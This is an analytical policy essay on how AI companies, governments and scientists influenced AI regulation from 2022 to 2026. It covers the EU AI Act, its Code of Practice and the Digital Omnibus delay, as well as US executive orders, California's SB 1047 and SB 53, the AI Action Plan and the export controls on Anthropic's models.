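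| October 2023 | Plan discussed in the three-way talks | Tiers, with outside audits for "very capable" models |
| 18 November 2023 | Joint paper by France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first |
| 8 December 2023 | Political agreement | Two tiers of binding duties |

Under the final Act, developers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In March 2024 only GPT-4 met the threshold, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024).

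The idea for these rules predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made them more urgent. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that three OpenAI employees told Commission officials in June 2022 that they feared the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. In its response to the 2021 proposal, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, had asked the EU to cover such systems.

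In 2023 the institute recommended treating foundation models and generative AI as kinds of general-purpose AI. The final Act uses a single category and drops Parliament's separate definition of foundation models, which came largely from a Stanford University paper. OpenAI had supported a separate category for foundation models. The result matches the institute's recommendation, but Gstrein and colleagues suggest that legislators may simply have valued the flexibility of a broad definition.

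There is strong evidence that the companies did not create these duties, because OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had all argued that the strictest rules should fall on whoever put a model to a risky use. The evidence that scientists or non-profits created them is weaker. These groups asked for such duties early and got much of what they wanted, but after ChatGPT's release officials had good reasons of their own to add them.

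### OpenAI and the high-risk label

In September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. The company recommended scrapping a proposed amendment that would have made generative AI high-risk if its output could pass for human work. It also wanted to be allowed to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without a lengthy official assessment, and it wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

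Parliament's text of June 2023 left out the amendment. It also contained an exemption that Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for".

The requests came before the changes, which is the first condition for a claim of influence. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied against placing the burden on developers, and the conservative MEP Axel Voss objected that the March plan would cover many activities that were not risky at all. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to lobbying, which peaked that March with 67 reported meetings between MEPs and outside groups on AI. The peak is weak evidence that lobbying caused the change, because the March plan would have drawn lobbyists to Parliament whether or not they succeeded.

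Wang (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same months, arguing that EU lawmakers resisted the multinationals until June 2023. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* is an undergraduate thesis at Peking University that uses process tracing. Much of the disagreement comes from which earlier position the June text is compared with. Parliament's June text was softer than its negotiators' March plan but stricter than the Council's position of December 2022, which had put off the hard decisions.

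The companies together probably helped to block the high-risk label, and the evidence is moderate. No evidence distinguishes OpenAI's contribution from those of Google and Microsoft. Sam Altman's tour of European capitals in May 2023 was less successful. He said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat. Parliament still voted for the new duties on 14 June.

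### What Google, Microsoft and Meta asked for

During the three-way talks, the largest American companies sent proposed wording for individual articles to member states. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several of these papers from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests. Meta's ran to 134 pages and copied the layout of the negotiators' working document, which had columns for the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions and a fourth for the agreed text. Meta put "Meta's suggestion" in the fourth column, with reasons for rewording dozens of articles and sub-articles. An official could have copied from it directly, and few non-profits have the staff to produce anything like it.

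| Request | Who made it | Result in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Do not class general-purpose models as high-risk by default | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google | Met |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Met |
| Exempt models that are not on the market | Microsoft | Largely met |
| Cover only the most capable models | Microsoft | Partly met: only the risk duties are limited to them |
| Replace "environmental impact" with "energy efficiency" | Microsoft | Partly met: developers must document energy use |
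| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Mostly refused: developers must publish a summary of training content |
| Limit transparency rules to images, audio and video | Microsoft | Refused: the rules also cover chatbots and generated text |
| Reject a special tier for advanced models | Google | Refused |
| Regulate uses of AI and not the technology | OpenAI, Microsoft | Refused |

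Avoiding the high-risk label was probably worth more to the companies than all their other successes combined. Of the smaller changes, the removal of independent experts is the most revealing. In August the US government suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. In October negotiators were still considering regular checks by outside auditors for the most capable models, but the final Act lets developers run their own evaluations. Microsoft's request may have led to the removal, but negotiators could also have dropped the requirement when France, Germany and Italy attacked the model rules as a whole.

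The origin of the tiers is harder to establish. Google wrote in early September 2023 that the rules should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed tiered rules the same month. Microsoft called for a focus on the most capable models in a paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering tiers. Corporate Europe Observatory takes the timing as proof that Microsoft had inside knowledge. If that is right, Microsoft was adapting to a plan already under discussion, so its paper cannot be the source of the tiers.

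Google then urged the negotiators to reject the advanced tier, comparing it to regulating how a car is made instead of crash-testing it. The two-tier structure cannot be attributed to either companies or outsiders, because Google and Microsoft took opposite sides and a non-profit proposed tiers at about the same time. The computing threshold is also hard to attribute, because the US president's executive order on AI had used a threshold ten times higher that October.

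### Mistral and the three governments

On 24 October 2023 the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiers, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). In the second week of November, France and Germany led an effort to drop the tiered approach, and Parliament's team walked out of a meeting. In an interview in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, said afterwards that he would have put the chance of success that day at "maybe 0% or 10%". The article also reported the governments' argument that home-grown companies such as Mistral would suffer.

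Mistral, a French start-up founded that spring, built large language models. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper calling for codes of conduct instead of rules in the Act, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

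The final duties are binding, so the three governments did not get their main demand. But the Act lets developers show compliance by following codes of practice, and it delayed fines until a year after the duties took effect in August 2025. It also dropped Parliament's requirement that developers of every foundation model deal with risks to fundamental rights. The evidence that the three governments weakened the text is strong. They objected after a stricter draft and before a weaker one. They also represented almost half of the EU's population and, with one more country, could have blocked the Act in the Council.

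It is less certain what influenced the governments. Cédric O, who later lobbied for Mistral, said in 2022, while still a French minister, that AI needed more regulation. By mid-2023 he was helping to organise an open letter from 150 companies against the Act's approach. Mistral and Dust, another French start-up, were guests at a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later boasted that something he had said one week had led to a state announcement the next. Like Richard Olney's letter about the railways, the remark comes from an interested party, and the version quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory does not mention the AI Act.

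The German record is better. Aleph Alpha, a start-up in Heidelberg, met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat in August. The campaign group LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha argued for regulating applications of AI but not models, a position the German government adopted. The joint paper also stated that the Act regulates the application of AI and not the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*.

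That wording is weak evidence of where it came from, however, because the German government could have taken it from any of three earlier sources. The Commission's own proposal followed the same principle in 2021, OpenAI made the same point in 2022, and Microsoft made it to the Commission in March 2023.

Corporate Europe Observatory has explained the governments' change of position in two different ways. In *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, published as the last round of talks began, it called the turnaround "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying". Three months later it wrote that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales". The later explanation fits the evidence better. Wang also credits small European firms, which had closer ties to their governments and shared those governments' wish for technological independence. Wang's account is not fully independent of the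 Observatory's, because it draws partly on media reports and lobbying records from the same period.

The governments may also have acted for industrial reasons. In April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's series of meetings began, an internal memo in the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" on AI because of heavy media coverage. That suggests an early political interest in AI, though not opposition to rules for models. A government might also have protected Mistral simply because France had no other company like it, in which case Mistral's existence would have mattered more than its lobbying.

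Both companies were content with the result. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis spoke of "significant improvements on the finish line". There is moderate evidence that their lobbying helped weaken the rules, and French government files could strengthen it considerably. The evidence that American executives caused the three governments to intervene is weak.

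In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The two companies had taken different positions, however. Microsoft had accepted rules for the most capable models, and those rules would have applied to OpenAI well before Mistral.

The exemption for open-source models can't be credited to Mistral alone, because a company and a non-profit both wanted it. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), Macron openly pressed for exemptions that would help Mistral, and LAION, a German non-profit that supports open-source AI, also lobbied over the Act.

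### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission's AI Office organised a voluntary Code of Practice to explain how developers could meet them. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Drafting the code gave some scientists much more control than a witness or commenter has, although the Commission had chosen them and the final text needed its approval.

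Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl published before the Code was finished, argues that the companies still had the advantage. The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. The companies that build the models had dedicated workshops with the chairs, and 15 American firms made up nearly half of those invited. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend these workshops. At their own meetings, they submitted questions in advance, voted for the ones they wanted answered, and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

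Google made the opposite complaint to the Commission in January 2025, saying that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other organisations did outnumber the developers, but the campaigners were right about access to the chairs.

The Commission presented the finished Code as the work of independent experts with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and attributed the changes in the third draft to feedback on the second. In the first draft, the chairs had set out their principles, including consistency with the Act, attention to international approaches and duties proportionate to risk. By this account, a change that a company requested may have been a sensible correction.

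Two risks on the Code's list can be used to test these accounts: people losing control of an AI system, which is a safety risk, and large-scale illegal discrimination, which concerns fundamental rights.

| Version | Loss of human control | Large-scale illegal discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Companies must assess it | Companies must assess it |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Companies must assess it | Companies must assess it |
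| Third draft, March 2025 | Companies must assess it | On a list for "potential consideration" |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Companies must assess it | Not on the mandatory list, though companies must consider fundamental rights when looking for further risks |

After the second draft, Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical words, to make assessing the risk of discrimination optional, and the third draft did so. The request was specific and preceded the change, which rights groups and eight current and former MEPs opposed. The chairs may have had their own reason for the change, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. But the same definition includes effects on fundamental rights, so the Act did not require the change. The companies probably weakened this provision, and the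 evidence for this is moderate to strong. Minutes of the provider workshops could settle the matter, but participants say they never received them.

The copyright chapter changed in a similar way. Google and Microsoft objected that the second draft would make them prove their own compliance. The third draft replaced "copyright due diligence" on data from other parties with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

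The loss-of-control provision is weaker evidence that scientists prevailed over companies, because several companies already listed similar risks in their own safety policies. The outside testing requirement is fairly strong evidence that independent scientists created a safety duty. A non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation, and Microsoft had wanted independent experts out of the Act itself. The final Code nevertheless requires independent evaluators to test models with systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. The chairs therefore restored part of what the Act had lost, despite the companies' known opposition, though the exceptions may reflect company pressure.

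Independent experts wrote both the testing requirement and the draft that made it optional to assess the risk of discrimination. Scientists concerned about losing control of AI gained more from the Code than rights groups did.

Companies also had leverage because the Code was voluntary. A civil society representative said that without their signatures it would be "a joke". Meta refused to sign, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral did. American officials also applied pressure. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the Code. That letter became public in late April 2025, after the third draft, so it is unlikely to explain the change on discrimination. Vice President JD Vance attacked EU regulation in February, early enough to have influenced that change.

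### The delay of the high-risk rules

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to simplify and delay parts of the Act. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

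The duties for general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025, and the omnibus did not suspend them. The omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reported, and banned tools that create fake nude images of real people. The companies that build frontier models therefore got no delay in the rules written specifically for them, but many also sell systems that could count as high-risk, and the rules for those systems were delayed.

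Companies had asked for more time. In July 2025 the founders of Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image generators, joined Mercedes-Benz, Siemens Energy and others in a letter seeking a pause. Dozens of start-ups had demanded a halt to enforcement a few days earlier, according to BeBeez. In its letter that spring, the US Mission had already pushed for a pause, and Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for one in June.

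In January 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an article-by-article comparison of the wider omnibus package with the large technology companies' requests. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026) summarised this comparison. It can show matches, but a search that starts from the proposal's articles will miss requests that the Commission refused.

The official explanation for the postponement is that the technical standards were late. Companies were supposed to use these standards to show that they met the high-risk rules, but the European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this delay a key factor in the postponement, citing the omnibus itself. The lawmakers who wrote that explanation had an interest in giving a neutral-sounding reason, but it fits the pattern of the delay well. They postponed the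 rules that depended on the missing standards, while the duties for general-purpose models started on time, even though companies had asked for a pause only weeks earlier.

However, company influence may have contributed to the delay in standards. A participant in the standards work told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that large technology companies led the process because they could afford the staff. That gave them a chance to slow it down, but the account contains no evidence that they did.

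Concern about Europe's economy is another explanation, and it was influential before the July letters. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, warned in a 2024 report that regulation was holding back European technology companies. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act over-regulates, sees Draghi's arguments in the language around the omnibus but calls its changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, saw a much more serious retreat and told Euronews (2025) that the proposals could let a biased model deny someone a loan without their knowledge.

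The delay weakened the Act for at least 16 months, but it cannot be attributed to lab executives. It is fairly clear that late standards would probably have caused some postponement even without company lobbying. Company pressure and governments' worries about competitiveness may have lengthened the delay or led to the added simplifications for business. The evidence is too weak to separate their effects, because companies, several governments and the Commission all wanted lighter rules by the time the proposal appeared.

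## United States: reporting rules, state laws and the federal action plan

American executive orders have no public drafting history unless somebody leaks a draft, so accounts of who shaped them rely heavily on what anonymous officials tell reporters. California publishes each amended version of a bill, which makes its AI laws easier to trace.

### The 2023 reporting rule

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks with governments, and to publish what their systems could and could not do.

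President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made some of this compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. As far as outsiders could tell, no model then on the market had crossed the threshold.

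Several groups had already proposed parts of this in public. The pause letter that Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed in March 2023 also called for governments to track powerful AI systems and large pools of computing power, but it specified no computing threshold, and its main request, for a pause, was not met. In May Sam Altman told senators that a computing threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, though he preferred a threshold based on capabilities. In July the paper on "frontier AI" by researchers from universities, think tanks and companies recommended registration and reporting.

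More specific evidence points to a fourth group, policy researchers. Politico reported in December 2023 that researchers at RAND, a non-profit research institute that works largely for the US government, had helped draft the order and had pressed for its reporting rules. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had previously worked in Biden's White House. RAND had also received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder had invested in Anthropic, so an analyst should flag the tie. Helping to draft an order is much better evidence of influence than a public letter. There is moderate evidence that outsiders shaped the reporting rules, but these outsiders had government experience and were not university computer scientists.

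The leading companies had little reason to fight a rule that resembled their own promises. Opposition came mainly from Republicans and from trade associations such as NetChoice. Donald Trump called Biden's order "dangerous" and campaigned on repealing it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He revoked it on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports four months earlier but had not finalized it, so the reporting duty lapsed. Party politics explains the repeal better than lobbying by lab executives, because repeal had been in the Republican platform since July 2024.

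The companies' voluntary commitments did not depend on the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had also signed agreements in 2024 giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major new models before release, and these agreements outlasted the order. The computing threshold also survived in California.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. One of its sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill from Wiener.

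| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one |
| Preventing harm | Take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or comparable damage | No general duty |
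| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down fully | No duty |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | Protection from retaliation |

Both the companies and the scientists were divided among themselves over SB 1047. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton supported it, while Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, another Stanford computer scientist, opposed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024. In August Wiener made two of them, dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He publicly acknowledged Anthropic's part in the amendments. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed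 its costs. The dated request, its close match with the amendments and Wiener's acknowledgement are strong evidence that a frontier AI company changed the bill's text.

The veto is harder to attribute. OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted it, but so did Li, Ng, Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI had argued that the federal government should set such rules, but Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Some company critics and some independent critics had made the same argument. Company opposition probably contributed to the veto, though no public document connects the veto to a particular company's request.

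Newsom then asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead an expert group on frontier AI. The investors in Li's start-up included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned against SB 1047. The group's final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out on 17 June 2025. It recommended transparency about safety practices, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and outside assessment, but did not endorse a bill.

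The timing suggests that the group influenced the bill. When Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents in July, three weeks after the group's final report, and the legislature wrote in the law's findings that the group had recommended "sound principles". However, the group did not originate these duties, because SB 1047 had contained versions of them a year before. Its main contribution may have been political, because Newsom could not easily veto recommendations from experts he had chosen. The evidence that the group helped the bill become law is fairly strong, but the evidence that it determined the bill's contents is weaker.

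The experts had less success with outside assessment. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote. The public record does not show who persuaded it to do so. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European schemes. The law contains a much narrower version of this, which lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports.

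### Company requests in the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University study by Dinesh, compares the plan with what companies had asked for and concludes that they won several favourable provisions. The study draws on 36 company comments from several consultations, but the comparison includes comments on the plan itself from only seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir.

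Dinesh argues that the similarities can't be a coincidence because agencies must by law consider every relevant comment, but that duty doesn't cover requests for information like this one. The study also compares the plan only with what companies wanted, so it can't show whether anyone else asked for the same things. Just Security, a law and policy forum, helps fill that gap with a roundup of submissions, including those from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown; the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank; and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group. The table combines the two sources.

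| Request | Who made it | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Amazon | Partly met: agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |
| Federal testing of models for security risks | Anthropic, Amazon, Google, CNAS, CSET | Met |
| Support for open models | Meta, CDT, CNAS, CSET | Met |
| Exemptions from environmental review for data centres | OpenAI, CNAS | Met |
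| Nationwide water permit for data centres | Meta | Partly met: agencies should explore one |
| Action against chip smuggling | Anthropic, CNAS | Met |
| 50 gigawatts of extra power for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | No such target |
| Protection for training on copyrighted material | OpenAI, Google | Left out |
| National database of AI incidents | CNAS, CSET | Left out, though the plan has other measures on incidents |
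| Independent oversight of AI in national security | CDT | Left out |

The plan fully met four requests, each made by at least one company and one outside body. It met neither of the two requests made only by outside bodies. This is a small, hand-picked set, but it suggests that research centres did best where their advice matched commercial interests. It does not support the idea that companies got everything they wanted. Spending does not predict success either. By Dinesh's figures, Anthropic had spent $1.4 million on federal lobbying since 2020 and Google $58.2 million.

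The plan's support for open models matches Meta's priorities, but this is weaker evidence of Meta's influence than it seems. Dinesh calls the plan the first major federal endorsement of open models and credits Meta, the only large AI company in the study to make them a priority. But CDT, CSET and CNAS had all asked for such support, and the Commerce Department had advised against restricting open models in July 2024, under Biden. Meta may have reinforced the policy, but officials did not need Meta to suggest it.

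The permit for data centres is better evidence of influence. Meta asked for a new nationwide permit under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, which covers building work in rivers and wetlands, and the plan directed agencies to explore one. Few officials would arrive at such a narrow idea from a general wish to build faster. But Trump had ordered agencies to use Section 404 permits to speed up energy projects on his first day in office, two months before the comments were due, so officials could easily have extended the idea to data centres themselves. The evidence that Meta's comment shaped this provision is therefore moderate, and an internal draft from before March 2025 that already contained the proposal could overturn it.

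Export controls are Dinesh's main example of a company defeat, because the plan called for stronger enforcement, against the wishes of Google, OpenAI and Meta. But the companies objected mostly to the scope of Biden's Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The administration had announced in May that it would rescind that rule. Google therefore got much of what it wanted two months before the plan appeared, while Anthropic and CNAS got the action on smuggling they had requested. Someone who looked only at the plan would count a loss for the three companies and miss the earlier gain.

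Some of the plan came from neither companies nor scientists, and party politics explains those provisions far better than any comment does. IAPP found that few organisations had made "woke AI" a priority, but the administration did. The administration also used the plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

### The attempts to override state laws

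The plan's pressure on states was a substitute for a ban on enforcing state AI laws, which Congress had just rejected. In May 2025 the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly lobbied for the ban. OpenAI had asked in its comment on the plan for a federal override of state rules on frontier models, citing SB 1047 as an example although Newsom had vetoed that bill six months earlier. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed the ban in the New York Times. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

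That vote is strong evidence that several of the richest companies could lose a major legislative contest, but poor evidence that scientists or Anthropic beat them. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected to the ban, and senators had local laws to protect, such as Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Those politicians could have defeated the ban without help from AI researchers.

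The Action Plan then threatened states' funding, but it has no force of law, and IAPP could not tell whether the threat would apply to any existing federal programme. Dinesh therefore overstates the plan's effect in writing that it "functionally" enacted an override. Trump went further with an executive order on 11 December 2025. According to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025), the order directed the attorney general to set up a unit to sue states over their AI laws and revived funding conditions like those Congress had declined to enact. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, and the law firm DWT (2025) expected states to challenge any steps to carry it out.

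According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the White House delayed a leaked draft of the order after opposition from members of Congress, including Republicans. The final order still called for a federal law to override state laws, but it added limits that the draft had lacked, including exceptions for child safety. The timing suggests that legislators won those limits. Companies had made requests that match the order's aim before it was issued, but the administration had wanted fewer AI rules since its first week. Companies therefore likely strengthened an existing preference rather than created it.

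Lab executives took their disagreement into election campaigns. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz helped finance Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

### The order on early access to models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and restricted it to selected users. Officials led by the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then worked on an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give the government early access to such models. Anthropic had put the problem on the agenda as much by building a dangerous product as by arguing for a policy.

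The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to the signing of an order on 21 May, but cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks had telephoned the president that morning without other officials' knowledge. Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, was concerned that voluntary review could turn into licensing and hand China the lead. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

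This is unusually good evidence of influence, because Trump would probably have signed the order that afternoon if nobody had called. He may still have had doubts of his own. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said he "just hates regulation". The evidence that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg influenced the decision is weaker than the evidence for Sacks. Axios reports that both spoke with Trump before the cancellation, but another press account places their calls later that afternoon. If the later time is right, their calls could not have caused the cancellation, though they may have helped to keep the order on hold.

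Semafor explains the callers' success by the allies they had inside government, at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, had indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting, as Fortune (2026) reported the next day. The dispute did not follow the same lines as earlier ones:

| | SB 1047, 2024 | Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Voluntary federal review, May 2026 |
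|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Qualified support after amendments | Against | For |
| OpenAI | Against | For a federal override | For |
| Google | Against | Reportedly for | Not reported |
| Meta | Against | Reportedly for | Zuckerberg reportedly against |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | For | Not reported | Reportedly against |

Anyone who coded all five as "industry" would have to record both a victory and a defeat for industry on 21 May.

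Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) reports that the text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published in May. The law firm A&O Shearman considers the main change to be the cut in the government's access period from 90 days to 30, and sees the result as a compromise between the administration's security and anti-regulation factions. If the opponents wanted no access period at all, they gained 60 days on the preference-matching measure set out earlier, but they failed to stop the order. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls the result "a minor win for the tech industry".

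The signed text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models this covers, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Under another clause, nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing. That clause was already in the leaked draft, so officials had anticipated the industry's main objection before Sacks telephoned.

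The trade publication PPC Land likens the order to the compulsory requirement Trump revoked 17 months earlier, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also finds some of the order's tasks similar to those in Biden's. But Biden's order required companies to report test results and used a computing threshold, while Trump's invited them to hand over models and used a threshold based on hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service describes a wider shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security. This shift makes it hard to credit the order to scientists whose main concern was losing control of AI.

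Outsiders may have influenced the order's design. Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had proposed a similar period of early testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein note the similarity, but also that NIST already had testing agreements with leading companies, which officials could simply have extended. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president in a letter to make testing compulsory. He therefore faced pressure from his own base as well as from investors, but the order kept testing voluntary.

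### The controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after the signing, on Friday 12 June, the government took the far more forceful step of placing Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, notified Amodei by letter. The controls covered every foreign national, even inside the United States, and so applied to many of Anthropic's staff. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m. and that access to Fable ended at about 10 p.m. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

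In the terms used here, Amodei had access and voice but no uptake. He and his colleagues spoke with the administration after learning that the controls were coming, and argued that the security flaw behind them was relatively simple. The government imposed the controls anyway. Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

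One failure doesn't show that access is worthless. The government cleared Mythos 5 for a limited group on 26 June, after what Fortune (2026) called intensive talks, and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's security concerns. Direct contact probably helped end the controls within weeks, but the company gave up some independence in the process.

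Another executive's access to officials seems to have started the episode. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told White House officials that his staff had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and they sent him to Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 June that his call that day prompted what followed. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. There is strong evidence that the call triggered the decision, because it came before the controls and concerned the flaw the government later cited. There is no comparable evidence that Jassy asked for the models to be withdrawn. Amazon builds its own models, so commercial rivalry is a possible motive, but Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and stood to lose from the shutdown.

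Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists fear of Chinese access and general concern about cyberattacks as other reported causes. Bessent had been leading the response to Mythos partly because cyberattacks could threaten the financial system. Security concerns therefore explain why officials were ready to act on Jassy's warning, but they explain the form of the controls less well, because an American criminal could have exploited the same flaw.

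Political hostility is a serious rival explanation. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, stresses this history and Trump's record of punishing opponents, but accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

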